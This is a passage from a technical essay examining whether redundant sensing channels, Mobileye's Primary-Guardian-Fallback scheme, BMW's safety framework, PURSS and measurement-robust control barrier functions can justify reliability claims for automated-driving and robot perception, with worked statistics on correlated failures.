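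The second requirement is there because an average can hide serious faults. In their announcement of the paper, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that drunk drivers and people who text at the wheel pull down the human average, so matching it is a modest achievement for a machine that does neither. They add that society judges drivers by whether they take care as well as by how often they crash. Suppose a self-driving car crashed half as often as people do but never stopped for horse-drawn carriages. It would meet the first requirement but, on any sensible reading, fail the second.

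The company providing the system must be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that drawing it rigorously is one of the hard parts. For driving decisions, RSS does this with values, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car in front, that define exactly which risks count as reasonable. Perception has no comparable set of numbers. For rare errors that engineers can't easily predict or reproduce, including what Mobileye calls "AI bugs", the company uses redundancy, so that the system fails only if at least two subsystems fail (Driving Vision News reports this from the same 2025 talk). For these errors, the requirement can therefore be taken to mean that no single one should be enough to cause a crash.

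Two-out-of-three voting would meet this condition, but it works only for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake, and many driving decisions have more than two options. In Mobileye's example, one system recommends turning left, another turning right and a third going straight, so no option has a majority. Mobileye's solution is an arrangement it calls Primary, Guardian and Fallback.

Mobileye's investor slides use lane detection to illustrate how a primary system, a guardian and a fallback work together. The primary system predicts where the lane is. The guardian judges whether that prediction is valid, without making its own. If the guardian accepts the prediction, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback's prediction. According to a theorem in the slides, if each system fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the combined error is of order ε².

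The proof is short. Suppose each system fails with probability ε, and count a wrong verdict in either direction as a failure of the guardian. The car ends up with a wrong lane in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability ε².
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong too, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
- The primary is right, the guardian rejects it anyway and the fallback is wrong, again with probability ε²(1 − ε).

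The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote among three, because in both arrangements the result is wrong exactly when at least two of the three systems fail. Unlike in a majority vote, though, the systems don't have to choose between the same two answers. With ε = 10⁻⁴ per hour, the combined system would go wrong about once in 33 million hours.

The theorem shares the weak point of the 2017 bound, which is its reliance on failures being nearly independent. If they are only c-approximately independent, the limit becomes 3cε², and c can be large if the guardian checks the lane on the same camera images that misled the primary, because it may well approve the mistake. Somebody must also decide how far off a prediction can be and still count as valid, since a guardian that is too strict will keep switching the car to the fallback and one that is too lenient will let wrong lanes through.

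*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a BMW design and notes its strong resemblance to Mobileye's. The design is for Personal Pilot L3, which drives by itself in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. A comfort channel fuses data from all the sensors and normally drives the car, while each sensor channel computes its own safety constraint. If the car violates two or more of these constraints, it switches to a safe fallback trajectory. According to the paper, majority voting reduces both missed objects and false detections that could set off an unwarranted emergency stop. BMW's task is easier in one respect, because in extreme weather or after a component failure its system can hand control back to a person, which a driverless taxi can't do.

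The human-level requirement also makes the statistics much less daunting. If humans average 50,000 hours between crashes, the combination can match them even if each of the three systems fails once in about 390 hours. To reach Shashua's 50 million hours, each system could fail only once in about 12,000 hours.

However, a company hardly needs the multiplication to show that a car crashes no more often than people do, because it could test this by driving. About 150,000 crash-free hours would show it with 95% confidence, and 100 cars driving five hours a day would cover that in 300 days. By Mobileye's own argument, a new version of the driving policy would need another 300 days. Redundancy is more valuable for the second requirement, "no unreasonable risk", because it can prevent a single unforeseen error from causing a crash even when that error is too rare to affect the average. But nobody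 has expressed this requirement as a number, so a test can't confirm that a car meets it.

### Published results and driverless service

To complete the argument, Mobileye would have to publish a failure rate for each channel, with misses and ghosts counted separately, and a measure of how often the channels fail together. Neither its methodology page nor the 2024 announcement gives a measured MTBF for a channel or the whole system. Shashua's 2020 article came with an unedited video of a 40-minute ride in one of the company's cars. The video shows that the car could handle real traffic, but the ride lasted less than a ten-thousandth of the 7,100 hours that each channel is supposed to run between failures.

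Driverless service has also come later than Mobileye expected. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company was preparing to commercialise driverless robotaxis from 2026. Popa reports in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (2026) that Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA began offering free rides there in July 2026, in electric vans with safety operators on board. The vans use Mobileye's self-driving system, and Mobileye described the service to investors as public rider testing. MOIA also planned to launch in the United States later that year through Uber and the shuttle operator Beep.

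Gasgoo's *Mobileye Q3 FY2026 Revenue Edges Down 2% YoY to $492 Million* (2026) reports that by early November the Hamburg rides still had safety drivers, testing in Orlando had started on a closed track, and Mobileye had been approved for public deployment in Norway. None of these is yet a driverless service for the public. Popa's *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to launch its own robotaxis in an American city that year.

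Volkswagen may not remain a partner. Herger (2026) writes in *Wayve In, Mobileye Out?* that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported a plan to replace Mobileye with the British company Wayve. This may be a mix-up, because the web address of the *Spiegel* article that Herger links to names Nvidia as the company Volkswagen turned down. Gasgoo still listed Hamburg among Mobileye's robotaxi projects four weeks later.

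While safety drivers are on board, a serious perception failure should usually end with the driver taking over, which the industry calls a disengagement. The Hamburg service will therefore produce mostly disengagements and few crashes. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues criticised the use of disengagements as evidence that a car makes safe decisions. They argued that a company can keep the count low by testing in light traffic, and that the number of near-accidents is probably a poor guide to accidents in rare, difficult cases. Both objections apply equally to using disengagements as evidence that perception is reliable.

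## Whether two sensing channels fail independently

Multiplying the failure rates of two channels gives the rate at which both fail only if the channels fail independently. Suppose each channel misses a danger once in 10,000 hours. If the misses are independent, both channels miss in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses come from events that blind both channels at once, such as a lorry throwing slush over the whole front of the car. These events happen once in a million hours, so both channels miss together about 100 times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

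Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If each channel misses with probability p in an hour, and a share s of its misses has a common cause, then both miss in the same hour with a probability of about

sp + p².

Mobileye's multiplication keeps only the second term. The table shows what the first one does when p is 10⁻⁴.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Hours between joint misses |
| --- | --- |
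| None | 100 million |
| 0.01% | 50 million |
| 0.1% | 9 million |
| 1% | 1 million |
| 10% | 100,000 |

One shared miss in every 10,000 is enough to halve the result. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the same formula with s replaced by the correlation between the channels' failures, which is almost equal to s when failures are rare. They call a correlation of 0.01 extremely weak and say that correlations that low are rare in nature.

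In the 2017 paper's terms, a 1% share means that c is about 100. Under the paper's bound, the reliability required of each subsystem grows only with the square root of c, but c is roughly 1 + s/p, so it rises as the channels improve. If engineers make each channel ten times better and the shared portion stays at 1%, c rises to about 1,000, and the pair becomes ten times better instead of a hundred. To reach Shashua's 50 million hours, each channel would have to run 500,000 hours between misses, compared with 7,100 if the channels were independent.

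Testing might even increase the proportion of errors that the two channels share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging several versions of a program makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. If engineers test both channels on the same drives, they will tend to remove the errors that show up on those drives from each channel and leave the rest.

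### Hours needed to check

Engineers can test for independence by running both channels on the same recordings and counting how often they miss together. To show with 95% confidence that this happens no more than once in 100 million hours, they would need about 300 million hours without a joint miss, which is as long as testing the combined system directly would take. Measuring the correlation instead doesn't help. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that even if the true correlation is zero, showing that it is small enough takes at least 2.7 divided by the tolerated failure probability, or 270 million hours here.

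Mobileye's web page *True Redundancy* repeats Shashua's figure of tens of thousands of hours. Thirty thousand hours without a joint miss would show only that joint misses are rarer than 10⁻⁴ per hour, a miss rate that one channel can achieve alone.

The argument is older than self-driving cars. Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, made it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, about flight software that takes a vote among separately written programs. In the formula for the voting system's failure probability, the chance that two programs fail together isn't multiplied by any other small number, so engineers have to know it as precisely as they want to know the total. Suppose that each program fails once in 100,000 hours and that two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. If they failed independently, they would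 fail together only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure and might well conclude that the programs were independent.

Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence at these levels of reliability but can never confirm it. The remaining options, neither of which appeals to them, are to lower the requirement until tests can verify it or to stop trying to demonstrate it by experiment. Mobileye later took the first option by requiring failures to be no more frequent than those of human drivers. A useful intermediate level can also be tested. A thousand cars that each recorded eight hours a day for a year would collect almost 3 million hours, enough to show that joint misses happen no more than about once in a million hours, which is twenty times the 50,000 hours between human crashes. But the recordings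 would become a weaker test once engineers started fixing the errors they found in them.

A sensor system that passes a test at the usual 95% confidence level can still have much more than a 5% chance of missing its safety target. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which only one sensor system in five meets its target. If half of the good systems pass the test and 5% of the bad ones do, roughly 30% of the systems that pass are bad.

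Somebody also has to establish what was really on the road in each recording. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling one camera frame by hand takes between 5 and 90 minutes and costs between €0.775 and €22.50. Their most favourable scenario for showing that perception causes fewer deaths than human driving leads to these totals, at the lowest price per frame:

| What the engineers test | Frames to label | Cost |
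| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole system, directly | 1.5 trillion | €1.16 trillion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two channels with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |

Correlation between channels limits the benefit of adding a third. With correlations of 0.01, three channels reduce the data needed about 1,000-fold before some statistical corrections, while three independent channels would reduce it almost a million-fold.

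### Programs that failed together

Multiplying failure probabilities works well for hardware, because parts with separate housings and power supplies mostly wear out at different times. Perception errors seldom arise this way. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of test drives in which faults caused 14% of disengagements, while 69% came from built-in limitations exposed by particular circumstances. Two systems can have the same limitation even if they share no components.

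The classic experiment on independent failure is reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Twenty-seven programs passed an acceptance test of 200 cases, with a different set for each program. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

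Six of the programs never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as we would expect from their individual failure rates if they failed independently, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

Some pairs did much worse than that average. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same case.

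The students had made some of the same mistakes. Several programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student forgot that the angle they form could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, but rounding can make the two comparisons disagree in borderline cases. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others had made.

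Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not carry over to other problems. Their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They claim only that a system built from multiple versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. (According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with many versions again now that language models make them cheap to produce.) For perception, the biggest difference is that all 27 programs read identical inputs, whereas a camera and a radar don't.

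Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, give a reason to expect joint failures even without contact between the programmers. Some inputs are harder than others. Let the difficulty of an input be the proportion of all the programs that people might write which fail on it. If someone picks two programs at random, the probability that both fail on a random input is

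(average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty.

The variance is zero, and the failures are therefore independent, only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the probability that both channels fail is higher than the product of their failure rates.

Suppose that 1% of driving hours are hard for both channels, because of conditions such as heavy spray at night, and that each channel misses only in those hours. A channel that misses once in 10,000 hours overall then misses in 1% of the hard hours. If the channels are completely independent within those hours, both miss in one hard hour in 10,000, or one hour in a million overall. Hard hours can therefore produce as many joint misses as a common cause responsible for 1% of each channel's misses, even though no single event blinds both channels.

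Adding programs to the vote recovers some of the loss, but slowly. Eckhardt and Lee give a hypothetical case where a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input makes more than a tenth of all possible programs fail. A vote among five programs then fails about 100 times less often than one program, whereas the independence formula predicts more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ takes seventeen programs, instead of the five needed under independence. On any input where more than half of all possible programs fail, adding programs makes the vote more likely to fail.

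### Different physics

Mobileye has a good answer to this, because its two channels tend to have difficulty in different conditions. Cameras rely on light from the sun, street lamps and headlights, while radar and lidar send out their own signals. A low sun that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar. With two kinds of channel, the covariance between their difficulties replaces the variance in the formula, and a covariance can be negative. If the camera missed objects only in low sun, and the other channel only in conditions that never coincide with low sun, the two would never miss together, which is better than independence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example of fog, in which camera and lidar err in opposite directions, is an even stronger case.

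A car can also slow down when it detects that one channel has failed. In a statement on the Mobileye page, Shashua says that a car with two independent systems can continue operating safely if one of them fails. But during those hours the car depends on the remaining channel, which misses at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour at normal speed. If the car drives this way 1% of the time, those hours alone contribute a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which reduces the 100 million hours to a million again. Slowing down helps because the remaining channel doesn't have to detect obstacles from nearly as far away. With the figures from the worked example, a car needs 65 m to stop from 20 m/s but only 20 m from 10 m/s.

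Engineers can also search Mobileye's large stock of recordings for the conditions in which each channel does badly and check whether those conditions overlap. Even a few thousand hours in heavy rain might reveal a strong overlap that does not show up in the overall averages.

But channels that use different sensors can still fail for the same reason. A van that hides a child from the camera usually hides the child from the lidar too. Both channels may use the same reading of the car's own speed, and RSS is very sensitive to errors in that reading. They may also share a map, a clock or a set of definitions. Engineers who assume that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, as Uber's did before the Tempe crash, could build that assumption into both channels.

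Published measurements of how often real automotive cameras, radars and lidars miss the same danger are hard to find. Mobileye's page gives none. Berk and colleagues show how to plan tests for a majority vote among sensors whose errors depend on one another, and find that the testing is feasible if the dependence is weak. Their case study uses synthetic data, so it can't show how weak the dependence is in real sensors.

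Errors tend to bunch together in time because a gust of rain, a poorly reflecting object or a low sun can affect a sensor for several seconds. Driver-assistance software normally waits until several readings in a row agree before it acts, which filters out a single bad reading but not a run of them with the same cause. Weather changes more slowly and raises or lowers the error rate for minutes or hours.

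The closest published measurements come from image classifiers. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters, or objects such as animals and vehicles, and recorded how often both were wrong about the same picture. When both networks learned from the same pictures, their failures had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Changing the design of one network, or the random numbers it started from, made hardly any difference. Training them on separate sets of pictures lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66. If rare perception misses had a correlation of 0.6, a second channel would catch only about 40% of what the first missed.

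The comparison is harsh on Mobileye because the networks in those pairs were given the same picture. In another experiment, the researchers imitated different sensors by giving the networks views of three-dimensional digits from up to five directions. This reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the promised saving in data. They also trained networks to fail on different pictures, which could bring the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks worse. They say the findings don't apply directly to cameras, radar and lidar. The correlation between real channels is probably well below 0.6, but it has to be around 0.0001 for the multiplication to hold.

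### How BMW handles dependence

BMW's engineers and their co-authors start from the same multiplication in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, but they treat independence as a first approximation. The framework supported the approval of a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. (They chose the numbers in their examples for clarity, not realism.)

In one example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person in time. Engineers collect 1,000 representative encounters, in which the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. No misses in 1,000 doesn't prove that a sensor is perfect, so they estimate each failure probability as

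(misses + 1)/(encounters + 2),

which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors are independent, the probability that at least two of them miss is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops, so the sensor-by-sensor calculation reduces the data by a factor of 100.

The calculation uses only the number of misses for each sensor, not the fact that all three were watching the same pedestrians. If the second sensor's single miss happened in the same encounter as one of the third sensor's, the car failed to brake once in 1,000 encounters, and the same formula gives a failure probability of 2/1,002, about 180 times the calculated one. A record with no joint misses wouldn't show that the sensors fail independently either. If two sensors miss at once in one encounter in 10,000, the true risk is ten times the calculated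 one, but there is still a 90% chance that 1,000 encounters include no such case.

The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives an example of how sensors could fail together. Radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background. In a two-out-of-three vote, if both miss a stopped car, they outvote the camera even when it correctly detects the car. Mobileye's design is less vulnerable because it puts radar and lidar in the same channel. The shared weakness makes that channel less reliable, but the camera can still detect the stopped car on its own.

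BMW therefore studies each hazardous situation separately. One of them is a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes, which a car meets about once every 50 operating hours in the example. The car may fail to react in no more than 5 encounters out of 10 million. Showing this directly would take 2 million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of ordinary driving. The engineers instead proceed roughly as follows:

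1. They list everything that might affect how well each sensor detects the vehicle, such as its angle, the rain or the car's own speed.
2. They vary these conditions on a test track, preferably in combination. In an illustration with simulated data, 100 trials that changed one condition at a time failed to show that the stopped vehicle's angle mattered. A set of 96 trials that covered every combination did show it, and also showed that the effect depended on the car's speed.
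3. They keep even a weak influence in the model if it affects more than one sensor.
4. They connect conditions, sensors, braking and injuries in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so late detections and long stopping distances tend to come together.
5. They estimate how the sensors perform under each set of conditions and simulate the whole situation many times.

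The earlier example of hard hours shows why this is better than plain multiplication. A recording of 100,000 hours would contain about 1,000 hard hours, with about ten misses by each channel, which is enough to estimate that each channel misses in around 1% of hard hours. Engineers can then calculate that joint misses happen once in a million hours, although the recording most likely contains none. They can find the dependence from single misses, which are much more common than joint ones.

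It works only for conditions that somebody has thought to include in the model, and the sensors must still be independent once those conditions are fixed. BMW tries to make that independence more plausible by training the three channels on separate datasets and checking that errors in the training tools can't spread to all of them. The paper mentions standard formulas for any remaining dependence, including one that works like the shared portion s, and says the challenge is to estimate the values in them from rare failures. Butler and Finelli had met the same obstacle.

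### Recordings and labels

All of these estimates also assume that the recordings resemble the driving that the car will later do. They may not, partly because the fleets that supply most recordings carry older sensors. BMW's framework uses fleet data to learn how often a situation occurs, but not how well the new sensors will handle it. For that it needs development cars and staged tests of situations too rare to wait for. Driving conditions also vary by place and change over time, which is why Gottschalk and colleagues doubt that testing weakly correlated channels is a viable route. Hanselaar and colleagues note that in five or ten years a car is likely to meet situations that differ from those its designers had in mind. For example, a new type of vehicle could be unfamiliar to every channel at once.

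Labels are a subtler difficulty, because joint misses are the hardest errors to notice. If only one channel detects a lorry, the disagreement alerts the engineers, but if both miss it, there is no disagreement to alert them. Knight and Leveson found this problem in two earlier experiments with multiple programs, where the researchers had accepted an output as correct whenever two programs produced it and so could not have detected a shared mistake.

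Because labelling is expensive, engineers have a strong incentive to do the same with sensors. Berk et al. (2018) describe a statistical method that uses the redundancy among sensors to estimate their error rates. Comparing sensors this way can reveal much about the errors each makes alone, but to learn about the errors they share, engineers need another source of truth or an assumption about how the errors are related.

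On a test track, the engineers know which obstacles are present because they put them there. On a public road, that information usually comes from a person who labels the recording, usually by looking at the camera image. If a dark trailer on an unlit road is invisible in the image and gives the lidar no useful reflection, the labeller will probably miss it too, and the recording will count as an hour in which both channels correctly reported an empty road.

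## Methods that build perception error into the guarantee

RSS assumes that perception is correct, but every perception system sometimes makes errors. Researchers have tried to replace that assumption with weaker ones, such as "the measured distance is off by at most 20 cm" or "the true scene is one of these". The guarantee is still conditional, but engineers have a better chance of showing that the condition holds. The drawback is that the machine has to keep further away from things to allow for the errors.

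### Acting safely in every scene that might be true

*PURSS* (perceptual-uncertainty-aware RSS), a 2020 paper by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues from the University of Waterloo and Intel, extends RSS to handle uncertain perception. Instead of a single description of the scene, the perception software outputs a set of possible scenes and a confidence β, the probability that the true scene is in the set. The car may take only actions that RSS allows in every scene in the set. For example, if the set includes both a post and a child as explanations for a shape beside the road, the car must drive as if the shape were a child.

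If the true scene is in the set, an action that is safe in all of them is safe in the true one. Therefore

Pr(the action is safe) ≥ β.

"Safe" has its RSS meaning here, so the guarantee still depends on the assumptions about brakes and other drivers. The car also needs at least one action that is safe in every scene. It normally has one along a lane, because braking hard enough for the worst scene is also safe in the others.

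Listing every possible scene would take too long, so the software describes them all at once. In *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, a talk about this work, Czarnecki explains that the software replaces a number with an interval, a choice with a list of options, and a class of object with a broader class. The RSS formulas then use the worse end of each interval.

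In Salay and colleagues' example, the front car's measured speed is 30 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Suppose the rear car is also travelling at 30 m/s and has the braking and response figures from the worked example. The last row of this table extends their example to six standard deviations.

| Confidence | Possible speeds of the front car | Safe distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed taken as exact | 30 m/s | 79.1 m |
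| 68% | 29 to 31 m/s | 82.8 m |
| 95% | 28 to 32 m/s | 86.4 m |
| All but 2 in a billion | 24 to 36 m/s | 99.4 m |

If every car kept a gap of 99.4 m instead of 79.1 m, a lane would carry about a fifth fewer cars. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that caution can slow a car's progress and leave the trade-off to later work. The last row also assumes that errors still follow a bell curve six standard deviations from the mean, where almost nobody has data.

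The protection β gives depends on how often the car makes a decision. At ten decisions a second, scene sets that are right 95% of the time are wrong once every two seconds on average. Even an error chance of 10⁻⁹ per decision adds up to about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, if the errors are separate events. β also has to cover the whole scene. If the gap, the two speeds and the front car's lane each have a 95% range, the chance that all four ranges are right could be as low as 80%.

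Taking the worst end of every range can also be more cautious than necessary, since the errors rarely all reach their worst values together. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the probability that the RSS envelope is smaller than it would be with perfect information. Suppose the measured gap in the example has a standard deviation of 2 m. Allowing two standard deviations for the gap and two for the front car's speed adds 11.3 m to the safe distance. If the errors are independent, allowing two standard deviations of their combined effect adds only about 8.5 m.

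PURSS still assumes that the confidence figures are right. Salay and colleagues point out that learned software can estimate its own uncertainty, provided it is calibrated, meaning that sets labelled 95% contain the truth 95% of the time. In principle, PURSS can handle a missed object, because the set can include both an empty road and a blocked one, but only if the software's uncertainty estimate allows for a missed object. If the software assigns high confidence to an empty road when a lorry is standing there, no scene in the set contains a lorry, and the car drives on. In a talk given before the paper appeared, Czarnecki described the detection of unfamiliar inputs as still far from useful in practice.

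The ends of a 95% range are the kind of "worst" values that Koopman and colleagues objected to, but PURSS at least states the probability.

*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that saves engineers from reworking each controller by hand. It works on models written in Event-B, the staged proof method that researchers later applied to RSS manoeuvres. The program takes a controller designed for perfect perception and a description of the possible perception errors. It adds the errors to the model, which may make the controller unsafe, and then modifies the controller until it is safe again. Developers can use it to try out several levels of error before they choose a sensor.

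### Adding a margin to a control barrier function

A basic control barrier function keeps a robot in its safe set by allowing only actions with dh/dt ≥ −α(h). Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a term for the error in the robot's estimate of its own state:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + ε(K + L‖u‖).

The filter calculates h and dh/dt from the estimated state. The largest possible error in that estimate is ε, and ‖u‖ is the size of the robot's command. K and L measure how fast the quantities in the condition change with the state, and L covers the part that depends on the command. The added term is at least as large as any distortion that an error of ε can cause, so an action that passes the stricter test at the estimated state also passes the ordinary test at the true state. Dean and colleagues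 prove that the robot then stays in its safe set.

The theorem still requires a correct value for ε, correct equations of motion and, in every state, at least one action that passes. As ε grows, fewer actions pass, and eventually none may. Engineers often add slack so that the calculation always has an answer, but Dean and colleagues note that the calculation then doesn't necessarily enforce the constraint.

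In the earlier example of a robot that must stay half a metre from a wall, K is 1 and L is 0. If d is now the measured distance in metres, the speed limit becomes

v ≤ d − 0.5 − ε.

Suppose the measurement can be wrong by up to 20 cm. The robot stops when it measures 70 cm, so the true distance is between 50 and 90 cm. It never comes too close, but it may stop 40 cm farther away than necessary, which is a problem if it has to press a switch on the wall.

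Suppose a box stands 1 m in front of the robot, the wall is 3 m away, and the same rule is applied to the nearest obstacle. If the software places the box 20 cm too far away, at 1.2 m, the speed limit is half a metre per second. The ordinary rule allows the same speed at the true distance of 1 m, so the margin fully compensates for the error.

If the software misses the box, it reports the wall as the nearest obstacle, and the speed limit is 2.3 m/s. A robot that plans to move at 1 m/s isn't slowed until it is 1.7 m from the wall. That point is 30 cm past the front of the box, so the robot hits the box at 1 m/s.

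A larger margin would not solve the problem. The distance to the nearest obstacle was wrong by 2 m, so ε would have to be at least 2 m, and the robot would then stop 2.5 m from every wall. In a room 5 m wide, it could stand only on the centre line. In a larger room, a missed box could cause an even larger error. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) separates uncertainty about an object's state, such as its position or speed, from uncertainty about its existence and its class. A margin like ε covers only uncertainty about the object's state.

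### How the margins perform in experiments

Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to keep its tilt within limits. They trained a model on 800 labelled images to estimate position and tilt from a camera, and set ε to 0.2. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust one kept it inside. (The largest error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, a hair more than the filter allowed for.)

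Rober, Jia and How (2026) compared several later designs in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. For each filter, they simulated 1,000 flights of a drone that had to get past an obstacle with a radius of 25 cm. Some of their results at an error setting of 0.3 are below. In a simpler two-dimensional version of the test, that setting meant position errors of up to 30 cm along each axis.

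| Filter | Collisions | Ran out of time | Average time to goal | Computing time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.9% | 0% | 4.33 s | 0.01 ms |
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed margin, small | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed margin, large | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Command must be safe in every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
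| Worst case for drift only | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The filter that must be safe in every possible state works on the same principle as PURSS, and its timeouts show how over-caution arises. If the obstacle may be slightly left or right of the drone's path, swerving left is wrong in some states and swerving right is wrong in others. No single command suits every state, so the drone hesitates. A car has the same problem when braking isn't enough and it must swerve left or right.

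Rober and colleagues' "drift only" filter avoids this hesitation. It assumes the worst case for what the drone would do without a command, but relies on the estimate for which way to steer. Safety is therefore no longer guaranteed automatically, but once the filter has chosen a command, it can check, with little computation, a condition that proves the command safe in every possible state if it holds. The learned margin replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network. It gave the best combination of safety and speed in the two-dimensional tests, but it has no formal guarantee.

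They also tried the learned margin on a robot dog, a Unitree Go2, which had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot entered an obstacle's keep-out zone in three of ten runs with the ordinary filter and in none of ten with the learned margin. These samples are small. If the two filters were equally good and three of the twenty runs failed, all three failures would occur with the ordinary filter about one time in ten.

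The researchers set the error bound to cover both the drift and the sideways error, and gave the robot the obstacles' positions at the start. No obstacle could be missing from its map, so the experiment tested only position errors.

Other work addresses cases where the bound is wrong. *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper on robust barriers, proves that when the error exceeds a threshold, the guarantee still holds for an enlarged safe set. For the robot and the wall, this could mean guaranteeing 30 cm instead of 50. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) criticizes measurement-robust barriers for assuming a fixed error bound, and proposes an adaptive filter for inputs unlike the training data.

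### The separation distance for industrial robots

Factories already use margins for sensor error. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO (2016), the international standards body, published for robots that work alongside people, includes a formula for the distance at which a robot must start to slow down or stop:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The distance the robot must keep from a person resembles the RSS safe distance, except that the person may walk towards the robot the whole time. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.2 s to react and brakes at 2 m/s². In worse conditions, it takes 0.26 s to react and brakes at only 1.2 m/s², and the allowance for sensor error is 10 cm larger.

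| Term | What it covers | Normal | Worse conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S_h | The person's walk while the robot reacts and stops | 1.12 m | 1.75 m |
| S_r | The robot's movement while it reacts | 0.20 m | 0.26 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while it stops | 0.25 m | 0.42 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | How far a person can reach in before the sensor responds, plus errors in the positions of the person and the robot | 0.33 m | 0.43 m |
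| Total | | 1.90 m | 2.86 m |

Weaker brakes account for 70 cm of the increase and the sensor allowance for only 10 cm. If the measured separation were 2 m, a system still using the original figures would let the robot continue, although the person would be 86 cm too close.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* explains where the two error terms come from. A robot arm's position is typically known to within 0.1 mm, so Z_r is negligible. The uncertainty about the person, Z_d, comes from misaligned scans, coarse grids and low scanner resolution.

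The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, makes the formula mandatory for anyone who claims to comply with it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared this edition with the 2011 one in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. Part 2 of the new edition takes over the content of ISO/TS 15066, covers speed and separation monitoring in section 5.14.5, and puts the distance formulas in Annex L, which is normative. Part 1 excludes service robots that deal with the public and consumer products for the home.

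*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines the standard with a barrier function, h. The value of h depends on the smallest distance the robot predicts between itself and the person during braking, because the current distance can look safe while the two are approaching each other quickly.

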